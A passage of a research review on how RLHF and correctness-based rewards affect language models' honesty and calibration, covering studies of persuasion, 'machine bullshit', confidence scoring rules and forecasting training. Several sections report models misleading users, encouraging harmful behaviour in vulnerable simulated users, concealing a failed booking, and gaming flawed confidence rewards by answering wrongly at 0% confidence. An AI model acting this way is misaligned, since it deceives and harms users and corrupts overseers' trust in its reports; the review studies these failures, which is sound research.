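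After RLHF, the models' arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Before RLHF, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set.

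For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. Reinforcement learning itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the problem. In the reading task, the explanations remained unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and many people chose "not sure".

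These results may not generalise widely, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and the programming reward is closer to a weak software test than to a person's opinion. The paper's summary of its training data also lists the question and answer options as the reading model's input, but not the passage. If the model couldn't read the passage, it had little chance to become more accurate, and persuasion was one of the few ways left to earn more reward. However, other examples in the paper describe the model selecting fragments from the passage, so it isn't entirely clear whether the model could read it.

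### Claims that stop depending on the facts

A model that misleads people may no longer have accurate information about what is true, or it may have that information but no longer report it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two cases in *Machine Bullshit*. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true.

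In their main experiment, an assistant helps a shopper who wants a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's information about the cheapest product confirmed that it had the feature, ruled it out, or did neither. The table shows Llama 3 8B's claims before and after RLHF.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed the feature was absent |
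|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The middle row shows overconfidence as well as dishonesty, because the model almost stopped admitting that it didn't know. After training, a shopper would also learn much less from being told that a product has the feature. If the three situations are equally common, the model's information supported about 73% of such claims before training and 39% afterwards.

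Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed by asking it a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and reading its token probabilities. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. It is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs or consistently contradict them, as a liar's would, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

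This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on whether token probabilities fairly measure what the model believes, and preference training can distort those probabilities too. The table is stronger evidence because it compares the model's claims with information the researchers had given the model.

The approval in this training came from a simulated shopper. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, explains that a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper and chose between two conversations before learning whether the purchase was any good. As training continued, the simulated shopper's ratings rose while the real value of its purchases fell. As a remedy, the group proposes collecting ratings after the shopper knows the outcome.

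The trained models also misled people more on other tasks, though the increase was much smaller. Across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, four types of misleading language each became about 8 to 10 percentage points more common. One was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. These figures are less reliable than those in the shopping table because another language model identified the cases, and human reviewers who checked its work often disagreed with one another about what counted.

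### Learning which users to mislead

The rewards discussed so far encourage whatever wins the average judge's approval. When the ratings come from the user, a model can learn to tailor its behavior to that person, using what it learns about them from the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, because repeatedly training a model on real people seeking help with problems such as addiction would be unethical and expensive.

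In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or stealing. Some users rewarded encouragement, and their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others appeared independent and gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Encouraging everyone would have lost reward with the other 98%, so the model could get the highest reward only by telling the groups apart.

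The researchers designed the simulated vulnerable users to reward such advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do the same. It does show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of such users if one exists. The same kind of training produced harmful behaviour in Llama 3 8B and several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

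Standard safeguards helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the therapy training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In a separate setting, where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, ordinary training had taught the assistant to claim the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned instead to discourage the user from booking, for example by questioning whether the trip was a good idea.

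Ordinary sycophancy tests often failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests developed by Sharma and colleagues, and the therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. Models that had also received safety examples could even look less harmful on standard tests while still encouraging vulnerable users. A low average score is therefore little evidence of how a model treats a small group of users unless the test includes people like them.

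Williams and colleagues point out that a model is less able to target paid labellers in this way, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can still exploit weaknesses that many labellers share, such as lack of time or a preference for confident answers.

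## Rewards for correct answers, with and without a score for confidence

Checking answers against a key removes most of a model's incentive to persuade, but the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one still gives it no incentive to express doubt. Researchers have tried to fix this by penalizing wrong answers or by scoring the confidence the model states with each answer.

### Why a guess always pays

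A model that has probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and 0 by saying "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so under this scoring even a random guess does better on average than abstaining.

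Kalai and colleagues wrote mainly about benchmarks. Of ten popular ones they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who pick models by these scores will favour models that guess, and using the same scores as training rewards also favours guessing.

A base model already invents facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, before it is trained with rewards. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reward therefore doesn't explain where false statements come from, only why later training doesn't teach the model to hold them back.

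### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, so answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower. Answering therefore pays only above the threshold. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

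| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Some school examinations have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold, because the right time to abstain depends on the penalty. One model could then do well at every threshold by answering more questions when the penalty for mistakes is small and fewer when it is large. But a single threshold tests only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. A model can pass at 75% without distinguishing an 80% chance of being correct from a 99% chance.

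### Why confidence rises when it earns nothing

Since the 1-or-0 reward ignores stated confidence, it isn't obvious why training on it should make a model more confident.

Token probabilities are the easier case because they determine which answer the model gives, and so affect the reward. Suppose again that a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, matching how often each is right, and can't tell which is right in a given case. It earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but would earn 0.60 by always giving the first answer. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer toward 100%, much as preference collapse does.

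Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, similarly prove that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. They also state that every best solution has this form, which is too strong, since a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a binary reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, expected calibration error counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

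Stated confidence needs a different explanation. Nobody has firmly established one, but stated confidence may be a side effect of how the model learns to write. In an example from Damani and colleagues, a model has to name the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas from paragraphs that don't mention it. Before training, the model wrote that he had appeared in films from several countries, which didn't settle the question. It then guessed Italian, because the film named in the question, *Fugitive in Trieste*, has an Italian city in its title, and stated 80% confidence. After training on a binary reward, the model simply wrote that Sernas was an American actor. A model that states its confidence after writing something like that has not written down any doubts to take into account.

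The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), may contribute. It samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Under a binary reward, if every answer in the group is wrong, they all score 0 and none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the question. It therefore can't learn about its limits from the questions furthest beyond its ability.

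### Adding a score for confidence

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence, q, between 0 and 1, and subtract the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

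The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. An honest model receives p², which grows with p, so it still gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, a model receives 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.27 for stating 30%. Unlike the linear correction by Leng and colleagues, the squared term makes the reward highest when the model states the true probability.

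### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence, the penalty is −ln(q) when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. For any given answer, a model minimizes its expected penalty under either rule by reporting its confidence honestly. But unlike a weather forecaster, who can't make rain less likely, a model chooses its own answer and can choose one that is certain to be wrong. If it then states 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and receives no penalty.

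The table shows what an honest model earns on average under four rewards.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus logarithmic | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

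With the logarithmic score, an answer that is 60% likely to be right earns less on average than a deliberately wrong one, and the break-even point is about 65%. At low confidence, a right answer is penalized more than a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the logarithmic penalty is 2.30 for a right answer and 0.11 for a wrong one, and the 1-point bonus for correctness doesn't cover the difference. The Brier penalties at 10% are 0.81 and 0.01, so the bonus covers the difference. Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the bonus must be at least as large as the largest extra penalty a right answer can incur. That extra penalty never exceeds 1 for the Brier score but has no limit for the logarithmic score.

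They tested this on a small artificial task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next draw. It could instead give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, it did so nearly every time, and its accuracy and ECE were both 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and its ECE was 0.02. On real questions, accuracy and calibration were only slightly worse with the logarithmic score.

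In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found models gaming these rewards on ordinary datasets. One test used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs, with some paragraphs removed at random. The figures are for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
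|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the condition, because the penalty for a right answer at low confidence can then be almost 2 points larger than the penalty for a wrong one. Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but did little damage on an easier set. Models therefore won't always exploit a flawed reward, so a good result on one dataset doesn't show that the reward is safe on another.

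Tan and colleagues also connect the Brier reward to the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a model plays the threshold game at every t between 0 and 1 at once, and stating a confidence q commits it to answering at every threshold below q. Give the game at each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t) and add up the results. A right answer then earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong one earns

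−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −q²

Damani and colleagues use exactly these rewards. Other positive weights also give rewards that a model can't game in this way, provided the total reward stays finite. In theory, a model earns the most under any of them by reporting its confidence honestly. In practice, the trained models were over- or underconfident by different amounts, which suggests that training stopped short of the ideal solution.

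### What happened in training

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both relevant paragraphs, a third included one and a third included neither. They rewarded one copy of the model only for correctness. Another copy wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then a confidence score, and its reward was correctness minus the Brier penalty. They tested the two copies on 1,000 questions that included both relevant paragraphs, and on six other datasets covering general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

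| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

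On HotpotQA, the binary reward lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. A model that claims certainty every time has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, and the trained model's accuracy was 63%. Its ECE also fits this pattern on each of the six other datasets, to within rounding, and an AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. Most of the overconfidence was there before training, when the model's average confidence on HotpotQA was probably about 93%, judging from its accuracy and ECE.

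The researchers asked the model trained on correctness for its confidence only after training, by adding a sentence to the end of its reply. The comparison is a little unfair because this model had never practised stating its confidence. To check how much practice in writing an analysis mattered, they asked this model to write one too, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the other model from writing its analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the difference in calibration came from the reward.

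The result on the other six sets is less impressive than it looks. If the model trained with the Brier penalty had stated 56%, its average accuracy, for every answer, its average ECE would have been 0.23, almost the same as the 0.21 it achieved. Most of the improvement over 0.46 therefore required only lower confidence overall, which is also most of what people learned from calibration feedback. On CommonsenseQA, where the model was right 91% of the time, its ECE was 0.30, which implies an average confidence of only about 61%. The overconfident model's ECE there was better, at 0.09, because near-certainty suits an easy test. Still, an AUROC of 0.68 shows that the model trained with the Brier penalty also learned something about which of its answers were more likely to be wrong.

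Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. On mathematics tests, ECE was 0.39 before training, 0.26 with the binary reward and 0.10 with the Brier penalty. On other subjects, the corresponding ECEs were 0.45, 0.49 and 0.25. Accuracy on the mathematics tests was about 73% with both rewards. In one variant, the researchers first showed the model 500 written examples of good uncertainty analysis. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer box. Instructing it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

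With two other models trained on HotpotQA, the Brier penalty again improved calibration on both HotpotQA and other subjects. The binary reward hardly changed calibration on other subjects, with ECE staying at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and rising from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. A binary reward clearly fails to correct overconfidence, but how much it worsens the problem depends on the model.

Damani and colleagues also tried giving the model half a point for abstaining, so that answering was worthwhile only if it had more than a 50% chance of being correct. They then told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only a little better than with the binary reward. This fits the concern that a single threshold doesn't teach fine distinctions in confidence.

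All these figures depend on how the program marks answers. HotpotQA training used exact matching, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that this can mark a valid answer wrong because the key doesn't list it. For example, the key for the question about Jacques Sernas was "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching would reject "French", which the model trained with the Brier penalty answered with 40% confidence. A model trained this way learns to predict whether its wording will match the key, which is close to, but not the same as, predicting whether its answer is right.

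### The cost in accuracy

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with three models trained on mathematics. The Brier penalty sometimes reduced accuracy, although in theory it shouldn't. Each cell gives the result for correctness alone, then for correctness minus the Brier penalty.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Accuracy on other subjects | ECE on other subjects |
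|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 47.6% → 46.0% | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 47.2% → 51.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 40.5% → 42.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 |

The gain in calibration holds up well in this independent test, but accuracy in mathematics falls by anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 7.

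Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration during training. If a model is overconfident, and its right responses tend to be more confident than its wrong ones, then a step that makes right responses more likely also raises its average confidence, and a step that lowers its confidence makes right responses less likely. Another possible cause is the reward formula. Under a binary reward, improving from a 10% chance of being right to 20% adds 0.10 to the average reward. Under the Brier version, the same improvement adds 0.03, from 0.01 to 0.04, if the model reports its true chance of being right. The model therefore gains less from improving on hard questions than it would under the binary reward, and more from improving on easy ones. Tan and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this explanation. With the Brier penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions in each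 dataset was 0.7 to 2.1 points lower than with the binary reward.

Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by rewarding the answer and the confidence separately, with each reward changing only its own part of the response. They compare the stated confidence partly with whether the answer was right, and partly with the share of the model's sampled answers to the same question that were right. If 5 of 8 answers were right, for example, the second target is about 63%. This target matters because they penalise the absolute difference between confidence and target, not its square. Measured against single results, the absolute difference isn't a proper score, because a model can lower its penalty by misstating its confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average error of 0.48 if it says 60% and only 0.40 if it says 100%. Trained with both targets, Qwen3-8B matched the accuracy of the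 binary reward on five mathematics tests, and its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) separates the two goals differently. It measures the model's confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens, so training can adjust that number directly instead of relying on the model to sample better ones. It reports gains in both accuracy and calibration.

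Lee and Lee keep the Brier reward but also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning. They subtract a penalty when the answer is right but the model's confidence in the answer differs from its confidence in the reasoning, and another when the answer is wrong and confidence in the reasoning was high. Accuracy on mathematics recovered to within 3 points of the accuracy with the binary reward for all three models, and calibration improved further. However, with the extra penalties, a model no longer earns the most by stating its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model that is right 60% of the time earns the most by stating about 48%. The method probably works partly by countering overconfidence that training would otherwise leave, so it could make an already well-calibrated model too cautious.

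### Declining to answer

"I don't know", or a request for missing details, often serves a user better than a percentage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hold back when a question has no definite answer, using more than 35,000 such questions mixed with answerable ones. In one of the unanswerable questions, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model held back from a definite answer. Another language model judged the responses, and it agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time.

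Two models trained for long reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they often made up information missing from the questions. Both models had learned by imitating written reasoning and not from a binary reward, so the result doesn't show the effect of RLVR, although people often cite it against RLVR.

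The better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved as the models trained on written examples and then on preferences, and it got worse after RLVR. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during training on written examples. So preference training seems to have helped abstention, and RLVR harmed it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that clear-cut rewards for correctness make models handle uncertain questions badly. If the RLVR questions all had answers, this is also a case of Hogarth's wicked environment, in which the learner trains on only part of what it will later face.

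The models often seemed to notice the problem, since their reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem and still fail to say so. Giving one of the models more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions but didn't improve abstention, and on one dataset it made abstention worse. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped considerably. This suggests that part of the failure lies in what the models have learned to write in their final answers, which a better reward could change. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

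### Evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built from the same base models, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. Both were right about 72% of the time, so better accuracy can't explain the difference. The ordinary version gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of around 85% or 95%, the two highest bands it used.

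The researchers trace the advantage to how reasoning models write, which includes trying alternatives, going back and checking themselves. The models' confidence became steadily more accurate as they reasoned, and calibration got much worse when the researchers removed this behaviour from the reasoning. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers showed them examples of it.

The count of 33 is somewhat uncertain because the published tables give identical results for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, probably through a copying error. But the main finding doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with assistants trained in other ways, not with the same model before and after a binary reward. Some of their reasoning models had also learned by imitation. Damani and colleagues agree that writing about uncertainty helps,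 and measured a small benefit from it even in the model trained on correctness alone. A binary reward can therefore have two opposing effects on confidence. It encourages long reasoning, which can reveal doubts, but it doesn't reward the model for reporting them. In Damani and colleagues' experiment the reasoning stayed short, averaging 92 tokens on HotpotQA, so the first effect was too small to do much to offset the second.

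### Confidence in several answers at once

A model that gives only one answer, with 40% confidence, leaves out the alternatives that make up the other 60%. A doctor would usually want to know them. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers and state its confidence in each. In one example, the model reads a patient's symptoms and gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

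The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average Brier penalty for the list. With three answers, each right one adds 1 point and each confidence subtracts at most a third of a point, so the model can't raise its reward by deliberately listing wrong answers. Where only one answer can be right, the format also requires the confidences to total at most 100%.

Puri and colleagues compared this method with taking three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the model that lists its answers averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses, up from 0.65, and used less than half as many tokens. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The reward is the same wherever a right answer appears in the list, so it doesn't particularly encourage the model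 to put the best one first. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first answer's accuracy rose from 27% to 48% on programming tasks and from 17% to 19% on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs.

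## Learning from the outcomes of real events

When a model forecasts a future event, nobody knows the right answer yet, including whoever will later score the forecast. A persuasive argument can't raise the score, and the model usually can't affect the event. The model also has to give a probability, so the score measures confidence as well as correctness. In principle, this makes forecasting one of the hardest training signals to game. But researchers mostly train on past events and hide the results from the model, which creates other problems.

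### From question to score

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) froze a collection of news articles at a cut-off date and generated yes/no questions about events that later news would settle. The model being trained saw only articles published up to the cut-off, reasoned about each question and stated a probability. A second model, the resolver, then used later articles to decide whether the event had happened. The resolver never saw the forecasts, so the first model couldn't influence its verdicts. The researchers trained the first model with a version of GRPO, using four forecasts for each question.

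They used the logarithmic score, which Damani and colleagues had found could reward deliberately wrong answers. It is safe here because the question specifies the event to forecast, so the model can't substitute an answer that is certain to be wrong.

After Qwen3-32B was trained on 5,120 questions, its Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its expected calibration error improved from 0.218 to 0.104. The untrained model had barely beaten always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score only to 0.239, so averaging out random variation can't explain most of the gain.

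### Why chance doesn't spoil the score

A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a probability was right. If the evidence supports a 70% chance of an event and the event happens, a model's forecast of 90% will look more accurate than its forecast of 70%, even though 70% was the right probability given the evidence.

| Outcome | Brier penalty for saying 70% | Brier penalty for saying 90% |
|---|---|---|
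| The event happens (70% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| It doesn't happen (30% of the time) | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecast gets the better score seven times out of ten. The honest one is better on average because it wins by much more when it does win. In general, the average penalty for stating q when the true probability is p is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term comes from chance and is the same whatever the model forecasts, so it doesn't change which forecast is best, but it makes the difference harder to see. After ten separate questions like this one, the 90% forecasts would still be ahead about 15% of the time, and after a hundred, about 1%. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which they wouldn't be if all the questions were about the same election.

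The standard version of GRPO can undo this advantage because it subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the spread of scores in the group. With only the two forecasts above, the higher-scoring forecast always gets +1 and the other gets −1, however far apart their scores are. Because the 90% forecast scores higher more often, training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

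Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to questions with several possible outcomes. It showed that the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how much the scores vary under each outcome. In the paper's experiments, the division worsened the Brier score but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the damage.

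### Training on prediction markets

In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and about 100,000 generated questions. The model saw each question once, in date order, because a second pass would have let it learn the results. The researchers tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

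| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, median of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread. Both training methods clearly improved the Brier score. The calibration gain is less certain because the researchers didn't test whether it could be due to chance. The market still did much better than every model.

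In a betting simulation, the ReMax model made a $52 profit on bets costing $433, nearly all of it on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. But every model made a profit, including the untrained one, so a profit alone is weak evidence that the training helped. The lead researchers on both papers work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company that developed the method.

### Questions written from the news

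Guessing gets a yes/no question right half the time, which makes it harder for training to reward good reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained mainly on questions that need a short answer, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. One language model wrote three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. Another rejected unsuitable questions, picked the best one from each article and removed hints about the answer, which left about 52,000 questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these and on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

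The choice of reward mattered again because the model now chose its own answer. Rewarding correctness alone left the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by stating 0% confidence every time. Damani and colleagues' reward, which subtracts the Brier penalty from correctness, fixed this but led the model to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns only 0.01 on average, so the reward did little to encourage attempts at hard questions. Chandak and colleagues added a second point for correctness, which raises the average to 0.11 without changing the best confidence to state. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

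Chandak and colleagues use the name "Brier score" for the Damani reward, so higher is better. In a smaller run with 20,000 short-answer questions, accuracy on a validation set rose from 19.3% to 22.4% and this score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. A model with 22.4% accuracy that stated the same confidence for every answer could have scored at most 0.050, so the trained model must have learned something about which of its answers were more likely to be right. On 302 test questions about events after Qwen3's release, the final model scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters.

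### Learning to look for evidence

A model can state the right probability for the evidence it has read but still have missed the most important article. Ye and colleagues divide a forecast's shortfall into an information gap, due to evidence the model didn't find, and a reporting gap, due to misstating what its evidence supports. A proper score rewards the model for closing either gap.

GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, was trained to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. The training set had 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. Forecasts of the same event are scored against the same outcome, so these combinations provide less evidence than 3,965 separate events would. Even so, training on several dates per event consistently worked better than training on one.

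On Ye and colleagues' main test, training raised the accuracy of the model's top choice from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors on all possible outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the yes/no scores above. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. They also had one version of the model forecast from evidence that another had gathered, and found that training had improved both searching and reporting.

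### Does the calibration carry over?

Chandak and colleagues also tested their model on three sets of non-forecasting questions: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects). Calibration improved on all three. This is encouraging, but the improvement could come partly from lower confidence overall. Because all three sets have definite answers, the results also provide little evidence about the model's confidence when it gives personal advice.

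Even within forecasting, gains didn't always transfer between question types. Training only on yes/no questions barely helped with short-answer ones, and training only on short-answer questions didn't improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. The researchers checked whether the model's long-range forecasts were consistent with one another. The model improved on most checks but became worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

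### Leaked answers

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. The material given to the model may contain information from after the cut-off date, or the model may have learned the result during pretraining. In both cases, the model can score well for confidence that it couldn't justify in a real forecast.

The first kind is common. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues initially selected contained the answer, and training on the unedited questions made the model worse at forecasting. Search engines can also leak answers, because websites update articles after their publication date. To avoid this, they used fixed monthly archives and, as a further precaution, only articles from at least a month before a question's resolution date.

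The second kind is harder to rule out. Turtel and colleagues (2026) state that all their training events came after Qwen3's knowledge cut-off, but Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3's developers never published one. The training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, and Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so its original training data may have included some of the results. Its Brier score before the forecasting training showed that its forecasts were nearly useless, which suggests that it had memorized few of the answers to the test questions. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by using only events that happened after their model's release.

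### Questions that resolve, and questions that don't

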